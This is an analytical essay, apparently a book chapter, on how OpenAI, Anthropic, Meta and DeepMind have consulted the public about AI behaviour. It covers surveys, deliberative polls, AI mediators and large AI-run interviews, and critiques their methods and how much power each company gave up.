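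Several of their lessons apply to any survey about AI. OpenAI reported that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were also more enthusiastic about how models behaved in general, so a company that recruits online will tend to get favourable opinions of its models. Most teams had serious trouble reaching people with poor access to technology. A team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, held discussions both online and in person, but found them difficult to transcribe because speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper worked less well in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. Some teams also noticed that opinions changed from day to day.

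In January 2024 OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to build on this work, as Silicon Republic reported. OpenAI described the goal as a complete process for collecting outside input and using it to train its models. Early pilots with about 1,000 people had some influence on the version of its model rules announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). The team made its first full attempt at the process in August 2025.

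### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. Anthropic's participants had written rules, whereas OpenAI's each reviewed five to 20 requests that a user might make of a chatbot. For each request, they ranked four possible responses, gave their reasons, scored ready-made criteria for a good response and could add their own.

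Ranking responses has an advantage over voting on general principles. People who agree that a chatbot should be fair may disagree when they see four answers to a question about universal basic income. But OpenAI chose the requests, basing them on parts of the Model Spec that it considered open to disagreement. A model wrote the responses, three of them to reflect different opinions about the best answer. Participants, who never saw the Model Spec, could rank only the responses they were given and could not raise subjects that OpenAI had left out.

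OpenAI compared participants' preferences with its rules by having its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the text of the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

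The figure of 80 per cent is weaker evidence of public support for the rules than it appears. OpenAI had already trained the ranker on data about human preferences, so its rankings would probably match people's fairly often whatever the rules. The company acknowledges that this training probably affected how the ranker interpreted the rules. OpenAI could measure how much of the agreement came from the rules by having the same model rank the responses without the Model Spec and comparing the results. The ranker also had to interpret some vague rules, such as one to "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which reasonable readers could apply in opposite ways.

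*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI's researchers, reports that about 17 participants on average rated each request. That is too few to show what people in 19 countries think about any one request. Conclusions about a whole subject, such as political content, are sounder because they pool many requests.

### How a disagreement became a proposal

OpenAI focused on the subjects where participants and the ranker differed most, and tried two ways to turn these differences into amendments. In the automated one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements and in participants' explanations, then drafted changes to the Model Spec. The ranker re-ranked the responses under the amended text, and the system kept the changes that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'.

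In the other version, a researcher read through the responses and drafted changes by hand. A model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported each change, contradicted it or were irrelevant to it. The researcher noticed things the automated system missed, inferring in one case that participants would want a chatbot to pick up an indirect hint of suicidal intent. OpenAI is interested in automation because one person could not read every response from a much larger group of participants.

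Both methods infer a general rule from particular cases, but someone who prefers a blunt answer to a question about astrology may not want bluntness about religion. In the automated version, an amendment succeeds if it changes the ranker's behaviour in the right direction, even if no participant would have approved the wording. OpenAI could have checked for these problems by showing people the finished proposals and asking whether that was what they meant. It did not, and lists the omission among the study's limitations. It also concedes that a process with so many automated steps may not seem legitimate, because people find such steps difficult to interpret.

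OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. The outcomes for political content and erotica are the best documented, with matching accounts in two commercial summaries of the announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

| Subject | What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision | Its reason |
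|---|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Allowing it | Adopted, as a clarification | The existing rule already pointed this way |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Many wanted more of it | Not adopted | The risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share supported it | Deferred | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

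OpenAI kept its promise on the first of these. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that this applies to any topic, politician, party or campaign. The older text already allowed general persuasive political content, so the change was modest. It mainly prevents a model from refusing to write a speech for one candidate after writing one for another.

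OpenAI's usage policies, which participants were not asked about, limit even this change. They prohibit political campaigning and producing political messages on a large scale. Under the rule that participants helped to clarify, a model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but a campaign that used ChatGPT to produce its speeches could be breaking the company's terms.

It is hard to say that the study changed anything on erotica. The October rules still barred it outside contexts such as art, science and news. They also noted that users and developers had been asking for a "grown-up mode" since the first version of the Model Spec in May 2024, and that OpenAI was looking for a way to offer one. The participants supported a plan the company already had, and the company kept postponing it for its own reasons.

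### The follow-up study

The second round of this work produced a dataset rather than new rules. Hitzig and colleagues went back to the criteria that participants in the original study had written or scored for each request. After removing unusable material, they published the full set of about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, along with a shorter version that keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request.

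The full version contains a lot of disagreement that the shorter one leaves out. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion requires the model to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another requires it to explain the Islamic context. The researchers acknowledge that the short version tends to reflect the dominant views among the participants.

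They then tested whether the criteria could predict what people would prefer. In a new study of 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before, each person ranked three responses to a request. Of any two responses, a given person preferred the one that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. The same scores matched the average ranking of the whole group in about three quarters of comparisons. Some of the gap is noise, and the three responses were often similar in quality. But the gap also suggests that a rule based on the average preference will regularly disappoint individuals, even when it describes the group fairly well.

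### Why the companies keep the final decision

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a range of departments approve the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Public feedback is one of several things that prompt a revision. The company wrote that many changes had come from feedback forms, published criticism and deliberate attempts to gather democratic input. In the October rules it also committed itself to the principle that "Humanity should be in control of how AI is used", though its employees make the final decision on changes to the Model Spec.

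OpenAI gives several reasons for overruling participants. They saw one conversation at a time, so they could not judge what would happen if millions of people made the same request. They did not know whether a model could reliably tell a user's intentions, or what other changes the company was planning. They also judged each kind of behaviour in isolation, for example approving of erotica without having to consider child safety.

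The argument about scale is strongest for tailored political messages. A participant who ranks one such message highly is judging it as a user who wants help, but the people at risk are the voters who would receive millions of them and have not agreed to anything. A survey of what users like is therefore a poor way to make a rule that mainly protects other people. In its October rules, OpenAI says that if a model would tailor arguments to users who asked to have their own minds changed, anyone could get around the ban by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

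This shows that someone should look beyond the survey results, but not that it should be OpenAI. The company has a stake in these decisions, since erotica could attract paying users and a political scandal could drive them away. One of the Model Spec's stated goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A regulator or a citizens' assembly could also consider the effects of a million messages, and would have less reason to worry about the company's reputation.

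The objection that participants ignored trade-offs is a criticism of the study's design more than of the participants. OpenAI asked them to rank responses alone, in one or a few sittings, without hearing from anyone else. If it had brought 100 of them together for several days with specialists in child safety and election law, they could have weighed the trade-offs themselves. They might still have reached a conclusion the company disliked, but it could not have dismissed that conclusion by saying they had never considered the risks. OpenAI says future work should give people more context and more time to deliberate.

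Anthropic's 2026 constitution says that the company has the final say over Claude because current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing the model. It does not claim that Anthropic has any special wisdom. This correctly describes who is answerable today, and it gives the company a good reason not to let a survey rewrite its rules automatically. If a rule turned out to be dangerous, regulators and courts would pursue Anthropic, not the people who had voted for the rule. But a company can be legally responsible for a decision and still promise to consult the public before making it, as public authorities often do.

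Another argument for leaving the public out is that people who prefer different styles of answer can each choose their own without a vote. OpenAI doubts that any single set of behaviours will suit everyone, so it lets users adjust much of how a model talks to them, including its default tone and style. It sorts its rules by how easily others can override them, and nobody outside the company can change the hard rules, such as those on weapons or targeted political manipulation.

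The hard rules need a collective decision because they bind every user and protect people who may never use the product. But OpenAI says that public input is less likely to change rules that rank higher in this order. The public therefore has the most influence over settings that users could already change themselves.

Anthropic's experiment used a formula to select statements on which the two opinion groups already agreed, and OpenAI looked for preferences that most participants shared. A developer that adopts only what nearly everyone accepts still has to settle the divisive questions alone, and those are the questions on which outsiders have most reason to care who decides.

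Neither company gave its participants a right to a response. OpenAI did publish its reasons for rejecting some proposals, much as Ireland's government had to. But the Irish government had accepted that duty before the assembly met, and voters could punish it for a bad response. OpenAI could make a comparable commitment by announcing before its next study that it will publish every proposal, show participants the final wording and explain each rejection by a fixed date.

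## Meta, Stanford and the industry forum: deliberative polls run for companies

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has people discuss its questions before they answer, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had people answer alone. It began a series of "Community Forums" in 2022, and in November 2025 five other companies joined it in a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta says it started by looking at citizens' assemblies, but its main forums are deliberative polls, designed with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. Organisers have used the method in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, and it contributed to constitutional changes in Mongolia, according to Democracy Technologies, a website about public participation.

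### The steps of a poll

The forum on chatbots that Meta held in October 2023 is the best documented. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Stanford lab ran it. Meta picked Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, where it has many users. The polling firm YouGov gave a first survey to 16,344 members of its online panels, which people choose to join. About a third (5,476) were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and kept the other 1,502 as a control group.

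Participants received briefing materials, checked by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against 38 policy proposals. On the last weekend of October, they met by video in small groups, moderated by the same Stanford software that Taiwan's digital ministry used the following year. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. The advisory committee supplied many of these experts. Afterwards the participants and the control group, which had seen none of this, took the survey again; 1,545 participants and 1,108 members of the control group finished. Participants were recruited and deliberated separately in each country, so the lab treats the event as four polls.

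### What a change of opinion shows

People's answers shift between two surveys even if nobody talks to them. The lab therefore subtracts the control group's change from the participants' change:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

The table applies this to some of the largest shifts, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

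| Proposal | Country | Participants | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| The same | United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
| The same | Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | Spain | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
| Take information mainly from the user's national organisations | Germany | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |

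About half of the German fall on past conversations also occurred in the control group. Without that comparison, the German and Brazilian results on this question would look almost equally strong. The German result on national sources is odder still, because more than half of the difference between participants and the control group comes from opinion in the control group moving in the opposite direction.

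Germany's control group was a poor match for the participants. Before any discussion took place, the two groups differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals, when chance alone would produce about two. The other three countries had between one and three such differences. One likely reason is that only 39 per cent of the people invited across the four countries took part, while 74 per cent of the control group completed the second survey. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from people who only fill in a second questionnaire.

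The lab compared 36 proposals in four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons, and found 30 statistically significant differences. If the forum had had no effect, about seven would have been significant by chance. Most of the 30 are probably real, but any that barely reached significance could easily be due to chance. The lab's tests also treat participants as independent, although members of a small group hear the same arguments and may change their views in similar ways. With ten people in a group and a modest correlation of 0.05 between their answers, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, and the margins of error are about a fifth wider.

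Even a solid difference shows only the combined effect of the process. It could come from the briefing, the experts, the other participants or the use of chatbots, since the share of people who had tried one rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between the surveys. A third group that received only the briefing would show how much the discussion added. A survey taken soon after the event also can't show whether the new opinions last.

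Chang and colleagues ask readers to also take seriously the opinions that did not change, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That is reasonable, although an unchanged answer could also mean that the participant wasn't paying attention.

A bigger problem is that Chang and colleagues claim the results apply to the general population of each country. The lab weighted the answers by traits such as age, gender and education, but not by experience of AI. About 60 per cent of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the forum, whereas the Pew Research Center found in July 2023 that 18 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT. Before the discussion, support for letting people use chatbots however they like was 20 to 30 points higher among American chatbot users than among non-users. If 60 per cent of a sample are users when the true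 figure is 20 per cent, a 25-point gap between users and non-users inflates support by about 10 points. A quota on chatbot use would have been a simple remedy.

### Meta's forums from 2022 to 2024

Meta began with a pilot on climate misinformation, with 257 people from five countries. In December 2022 it held a much larger forum on bullying and harassment in virtual reality, with 6,488 participants from 32 countries by Meta's count. It asked them how far the owners of virtual spaces have a responsibility to act. Connected by Data (2023), a British group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, praised the forum's scale and use of a control group but saw big limitations, including in how the organisers handled the briefing materials.

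The 2023 forum asked what principles should guide chatbots, including how often a chatbot should remind users that it is not human. Before the discussion, 34 per cent of American participants wanted a reminder with every response, and afterwards 19 per cent did. In Spain the share fell from 22 to 6 per cent. Many participants moved to periodic reminders, presumably because they had thought about how tiresome constant ones would be. Spanish support for humanlike chatbots rose from 38 to 54 per cent, while German support fell from 42 to 40 per cent.

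Participants gave some contradictory answers. After the discussion, 78 per cent of Brazilians wanted developers to limit chatbots to friendly companionship and rule out romance, but 64 per cent said users should be free to interact with chatbots in any way they desire within the law. At least 42 per cent therefore supported both. Members of a citizens' assembly would probably have noticed the conflict when drafting a recommendation. A deliberative poll has no drafting stage, so the company that receives the results can decide which answer to follow.

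Meta held the next forum in October 2024 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. It had 887 participants, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) records a control group of 1,033. Participants liked agents that remember earlier conversations, provided that users know about this and can control it. They preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones, and favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues. Participants in the 2023 forum were divided about humanlike chatbots, but the two forums had no country in common, so the difference does not show that opinion changed.

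The lab and Meta also promised to improve the programme, according to the lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Meta would publish more about how it uses the results and support independent researchers who study the data. The lab would hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them what Meta had done with their answers.

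### The industry forum

The lab announced the industry-wide forum with Meta, Oracle, PayPal and Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI for businesses. Microsoft and the delivery company DoorDash joined later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not take part. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed how companies should build agents and what people should use them for. With about 250 people per country, each country's results have a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points.

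Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* says that outside organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology (an American digital rights group), vetted the briefing materials for balance. Some also supplied experts for the live sessions. This is better protection against a slanted briefing than the Belgian AI panel had, but it does not extend to the choice of subject.

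Participants favoured agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks. They became more open to the riskier uses if agents protected privacy and asked for approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. People in both countries preferred agents that fit their culture, but wanted them to ask about their customs instead of guessing from their location or language.

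Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said more companies would join a 2026 forum with a wider scope. The lab had published no results from that forum by early December 2026.

### What the companies changed

Meta did not promise much in advance. In Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), it said the principles that participants chose "could then help inform our systems". It has since credited the forums with several changes:

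- The 2022 forum "played a direct role" in mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. Meta added it to the tools for people who build worlds on its Horizon platform.
- The 2023 forum guided features that tell users what its AI is doing, such as notifications.
- The same forum informed Meta's strategy on what chatbots may remember about users.
- It also helped designers decide to give AI agents a more neutral default manner.

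The last three claims come from Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*. The one about mute assist is the most specific, because outsiders can look for the feature. The others are hard to check, since Meta has not said what it would have done without the forum, and a company that builds chatbots would very likely have considered notifications and memory anyway. Internal documents from before and after the forum would show whether it changed Meta's plans.

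Meta's summary of opinion on chatbot memory is also incomplete. Meta reports "an overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users are aware of it. Between 74 and 84 per cent supported that, but in every country more people supported the version in which users could also see and delete their history.

The list leaves out one of the forum's clearest answers. After discussion, at least 73 per cent of participants in each country wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The forum had sampled adults and asked about users in general, but adopting the majority's answer would have ruled out romantic conversations with any user. *Let the Public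 Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) cited reporting on the guidelines as a reminder that small groups often make such rules "behind closed doors".

Meta has not named a product change that followed from the 2024 forum or the industry forum, and none of the other five companies appears to have done so. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the industry forum's findings underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards. These were already Cohere's priorities, so the forum gave the company no reason to do anything differently.

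### Questions about features

The companies asked how a product should behave in use, such as whether a chatbot should disclose that it is a machine, or whether an agent should adapt to local customs or get approval before it spends money. None of the forums' guiding questions concerned whether a company should build a system, or what it must prove before releasing one. Participants could say that they did not want agents handling their medical affairs, which comes close to those questions, but the organisers assumed the technology would arrive and participants were choosing uses for it.

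Meta's published criteria for choosing a topic help explain this. A topic must be significant and difficult, with several possible solutions that affect a whole area of policy, "not just a single product". The last condition sensibly excludes minor design questions, but it also makes it unlikely that Meta would ask about the release of a particular model.

A forum on AI wearables came closer to the question of who should have power over the technology. Its 319 American participants discussed data sharing and the roles of government and companies (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). However, participants who wanted the government to make the rules could express that view only to Meta.

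The wording of the proposals also made agreement easy. Many paired a feature with a safeguard, for example a humanlike chatbot "if the user is informed". Hardly anyone objects to being informed when there is no drawback, and support for transparency and user control was the most consistent finding across the forums. A harder question would include a tradeoff, such as a slower agent or a monthly fee for a chatbot that keeps no data. The question about reminders involved a tradeoff of this kind, and opinions on it changed a good deal.

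### How much of the decision a company hands over

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale for measuring how much power a company, government or other "unilateral authority" has given up to a democratic process. The scale is modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the machine. Two of the paper's fourteen authors worked at Meta.

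| Level | What the democratic process does | What the company still controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Informs the decision | Whether to consult, what to ask and how to interpret the answer |
| 2 | Produces a specific decision that takes effect by default | A veto or amendment, under a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | When to hold a process and on what, and a refusal only if the result is unworkable, illegal or outside the remit |
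| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition arises, such as a new model being ready to deploy | The design of the system |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | Nothing within the agreed area |

Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's forums at level 1. They say Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2023 experiment, was arguably a move from level 0 to level 1. OpenAI's collective alignment study also belongs at level 1, because staff chose which proposals to adopt without announcing criteria in advance. The industry forum belongs at level 1 too.

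Meta has given more power to its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that makes binding decisions on whether individual posts stay up. Ovadya and colleagues rate this power at level 4, but they rate the board's advice on general policy, which is not binding, at only level 1. The board shows that a company can bind itself to outside decisions if it wants to. However, Meta did not design the board to represent the public, and it has accepted only advice from the forums that are meant to represent its users.

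A deliberative poll doesn't fit level 2 easily, because it produces percentages that somebody has to turn into a rule. Meta could solve this by writing the proposals as finished rules and announcing a threshold beforehand. One rule might be that chatbots keep no memory of past conversations unless users turn it on, and Meta could promise to adopt it if 60 per cent of participants in every country support it after discussion. This would be level 2 if Meta could veto the rule only on fixed grounds and promised to publish its reasons, and level 3 if it gave up the veto.

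Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up the scale too fast. They list qualities a process should have before anyone relies on it, including representative participants, good information, resistance to manipulation and public awareness that it exists. A company that binds itself to a bad process may be stuck with a bad decision. Because so many of its American participants already used chatbots, Meta would have had some reason not to bind itself to the 2023 results. But Meta and its partners controlled the recruitment, so this weakness is a reason to recruit better before the next forum, not to stay at level 1 indefinitely.

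The scale measures the transfer of power within a chosen area, not the area's importance. A company could reach level 5 on its chatbot's personality and stay at level 0 on everything dangerous. Ovadya and colleagues address importance separately. They think the moral case for handing over a decision is strongest when the decision has large effects on third parties who cannot easily opt out, and their examples include the safety standards for releasing a model. By that test, the companies have mostly consulted the public about the wrong things. Users can often switch off a chatbot's memory, but they cannot opt out of a cyberattack carried out with somebody else's model.

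### Company forums and regulation

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines the purpose, design and results of the exercises that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned, and compares them with the wider aspirations of deliberative democracy. Company forums look weak by that standard, however well the organisers run them. Deliberative democracy is supposed to give citizens influence over the rules they live under, whereas a company forum lets users advise on a product, about questions the company selected, and they cannot vote the management out if it ignores them.

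Companies can reply that they never claimed to replace democratic government. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents the forums as a complement to what the company hears from experts and other stakeholders, a modest claim that leaves regulation aside. Ovadya and colleagues do address regulation, calling government action crucial but insufficient because developers know their systems better, can act faster than legislatures and operate across borders. They add that some governments are themselves undemocratic.

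The point about borders is the strongest. Meta polled people in nine countries about chatbots and agents in 2023 and 2024, and no national parliament could have done that with any authority. The point about knowledge is also sound, although a regulator can require a company to share what it knows. The point about speed is less persuasive. The lab published the results of the October 2023 forum in April 2024, and Meta then needed more time to act on them. Taiwan's legislature passed its anti-fraud law less than four months after the digital ministry's poll, though much of the text was already drafted.

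Siu, who helps run the forums, also thinks voluntary experiments "aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create incentives for companies to consult the public. A law could go further and require a developer to hold a poll before certain releases, have an independent body write the questions, and respond publicly to the results by a fixed date. The company would still make the decision, but it could no longer limit the questions to notifications and memory.

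## AI mediators and mass AI interviews: enlarging the number who take part

Citizens' assemblies are small because discussion takes time. Several weekends are enough for a hundred people to hear one another, but not for a hundred thousand. Some researchers and companies hope AI can remove this limit, since a language model can read far more than any human facilitator.

"Taking part" can mean being heard, exchanging reasons with other participants, or approving the result. A system can increase the number of people who take part in one of these ways without increasing the others. For example, a suggestion box can collect a million opinions even if the contributors never meet or agree to what its owner does next.

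### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, named its mediator after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that agreement emerges when people reason together under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system that works like a mediator who visits each party in a separate room:

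1. Each member of a group, usually of five, takes five minutes to write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, judging from what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to make a shortlist, which the members then rank themselves.
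5. Each member privately criticises the winning draft. The system writes new drafts in response, the members rank these, and they finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares drafts in pairs so that near-duplicates do not split the vote. Suppose three members favour a compromise that the model has worded in three slightly different ways, and two favour another draft. If each member had one vote, the three could each choose a different wording, and the other draft would win with two votes. In paired comparisons, every wording of the compromise beats the other draft by three to two.

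DeepMind compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups totalling 439 participants. One randomly chosen member of each group wrote a rival statement and could earn a bonus if the others preferred it. The others preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were usually longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs with some training, so a professional facilitator might have done better.

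Tessler and colleagues also tested whether mediation reduces disagreement, with another 1,692 people in 349 groups. They measured the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, which widened by about 8 percentage points on average. In a five-person group, one person changing sides moves the gap by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion. The gap did not change in a comparison group of 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. Opinions also converged in rounds where a human's statement had beaten the machine's, which suggests that a good compromise text matters more than whether a machine wrote it.

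The machine's statements reflected minority as well as majority opinions. The average minority made up 29 per cent of its group, and by the researchers' measure its opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Because these are averages, a minority could still have had little influence in a particular group. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that such systems should guarantee minorities some influence in every deliberation.

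DeepMind also held what it called a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for assemblies, found 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They considered nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while opinion on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the AI's statements and the direction in which groups' opinions shifted. Unlike members of a usual citizens' assembly, participants had only about 20 minutes per question and heard no experts.

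Later work can overstate how representative the sample was. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), for example, describes all 5,734 participants as representative of the UK, but most came from a crowdsourcing website and only 200 were recruited to match the population. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments. Today's models are much more capable than the one DeepMind used and would probably write better drafts, but that would not determine who agrees to take part. The same review reports a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A consultation about AI that AI helped to run would therefore tend to lose the people whose objections are most important to hear.

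### From five people to a thousand

DeepMind tested its AI mediator in groups of no more than five, so it has not yet increased the number of people who can deliberate together. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a 2026 essay by the system's developers, proposes to build up from small groups. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the mediator would write a statement for each table. It would then merge these statements in clusters of ten, and merge the ten resulting statements into one. Participants could inspect the text at every level.

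A concern that comes up at only one table would have to survive three rounds of drafting. If it has a 70 per cent chance of surviving each round, it reaches the final text about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The essay warns that a system rewarded for broad approval may produce short, bland statements when groups are large, and that it is hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes some that the model made up.

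Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never spoke to one another. They read drafts in which the machine restated other people's points. This spares people the worry of looking foolish and prevents anyone from dominating. But participants cannot ask each other what they meant, or discover that an opponent has a good reason for a view that looked like prejudice. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, calls much of this work an "engineers' democracy" that offers improved surveys.

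Stanford's automated moderator, which Taiwan and Meta have used, moderates small groups of people as they talk to each other. According to the developers' essay, a 2023 study found that participants rated these discussions as highly as ones with human moderators. An organiser can run hundreds of groups at once, but each person still hears from only about nine others.

| System | People heard | People who exchange reasons | People who approve the result |
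|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine, as tested | Up to five per group | None directly | The group ranks the drafts |
| Habermas Machine with merged tables (proposed) | Thousands | None directly | Everyone, if the final text goes back to them |
| Stanford's automated moderator | Thousands | Thousands, about ten at a time | None, since there is no joint text |
| Anthropic's interviews | 80,508 | None | None |
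| Simulated citizens | None | None | None |

### Anthropic's 80,508 interviews

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The company believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, asking a fixed list of questions and improvising follow-ups. Claude then sorted the answers into categories and picked out quotations, which staff reviewed before publication.

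Follow-up questions gave the interviews an advantage over an ordinary survey. Many people first said they wanted to be more productive, but when Claude asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted time with their children or parents. About 19 per cent mainly wanted AI to help them do better work, 14 per cent wanted help with personal growth or wellbeing, and 9 per cent hoped it would solve problems such as disease and poverty.

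People also raised an average of 2.3 worries. The most common was unreliable answers (27 per cent), followed by jobs and the economy, and the loss of human autonomy (about 22 per cent each). About 15 per cent mentioned weak laws or oversight, and 7 per cent mentioned AI becoming uncontrollable or threatening human survival. Hope and fear often went together. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

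Of the 80,508 people Anthropic interviewed, 67 per cent were positive about AI. This figure describes Claude's users and cannot be generalised to the world. A random sample of that size would have a sampling error of under half a percentage point, but everyone interviewed had a Claude account and had chosen to answer, and Anthropic acknowledges that active users have already found AI worth using. The company also asked about hopes before worries, which may have encouraged positive answers. About 23,000 interviews came from North America and about 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly three times as many people.

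The Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), another of the company's own studies, gives an idea of the bias. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for it in late 2025, including people who did not use AI. Of those who used AI at work every day, 54 per cent worried about job losses, compared with 70 per cent of those who did not use it at all. The heaviest users, about 6 per cent of Americans, trusted AI companies more than the public did and were much less likely to say that development should slow down or stop. Yet 74 per cent of them wanted the government involved in AI, about the same as the 71 per cent of all Americans. A sample of users may therefore be a fair guide to public opinion on whether to regulate AI, but not on how fast to build it.

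The interviews could not have shown how fast people want AI to be developed. Anthropic asked people what they would want AI to do for them and which ways of developing it would go against their values. None of the published categories of worry covers a wish to slow or stop AI development, so a person who wanted that would be counted under a heading such as governance or existential risk. The Public Record survey included slowing development for safety as an option, and 27 per cent of Americans put it among their top three ways to make AI serve humanity.

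### Whose values end up in the summary

If one company's model summarizes the opinions of thousands of people, its biases may affect the summary. In June 2026 The Economist gave 25 leading models the World Values Survey, a questionnaire about morals and beliefs that researchers have used in more than 100 countries. Most models gave more secular answers than people do and put more weight on personal freedom, according to the excerpts in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026). The political theorist Hélène Landemore concludes from this that models tend to compress the world's moral diversity (Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*). Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about technology, was struck by how much the models differed from one another. Both can be right, because the models can differ a good deal and still mostly give answers that are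 uncommon among the world's people.

However, The Economist asked the models for their own opinions, and a mediator has to report other people's. A secular model might still summarise a religious argument well, so evidence on how accurately models describe other people is more relevant. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate the moral norms of 48 nations and compared the answers with surveys of 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped others, particularly in the Middle East.

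Errors like these would matter in the Habermas Machine because its second model predicts how members would vote. If it predicts one member's votes less accurately than the others', a draft she would have liked may never reach the shortlist. Voting against the shortlisted drafts would not bring it back. DeepMind tested the system with British participants on British issues, so the results provide little evidence of how often this would happen in a global consultation.

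Language can introduce a further bias. The Economist cites research by Hannah Waight and co-authors, who put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less free a country's media were, the more the answers in its language favoured its government. If an AI interviewer or classifier has the same bias, some differences between regions will come from the model. In Anthropic's interviews, East Asians mentioned governance less often than North Americans (12 per cent against 18). People who read the original languages would need to check the answers to establish that none of this gap came from how they were classified.

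### Crowds that never meet and citizens who do not exist

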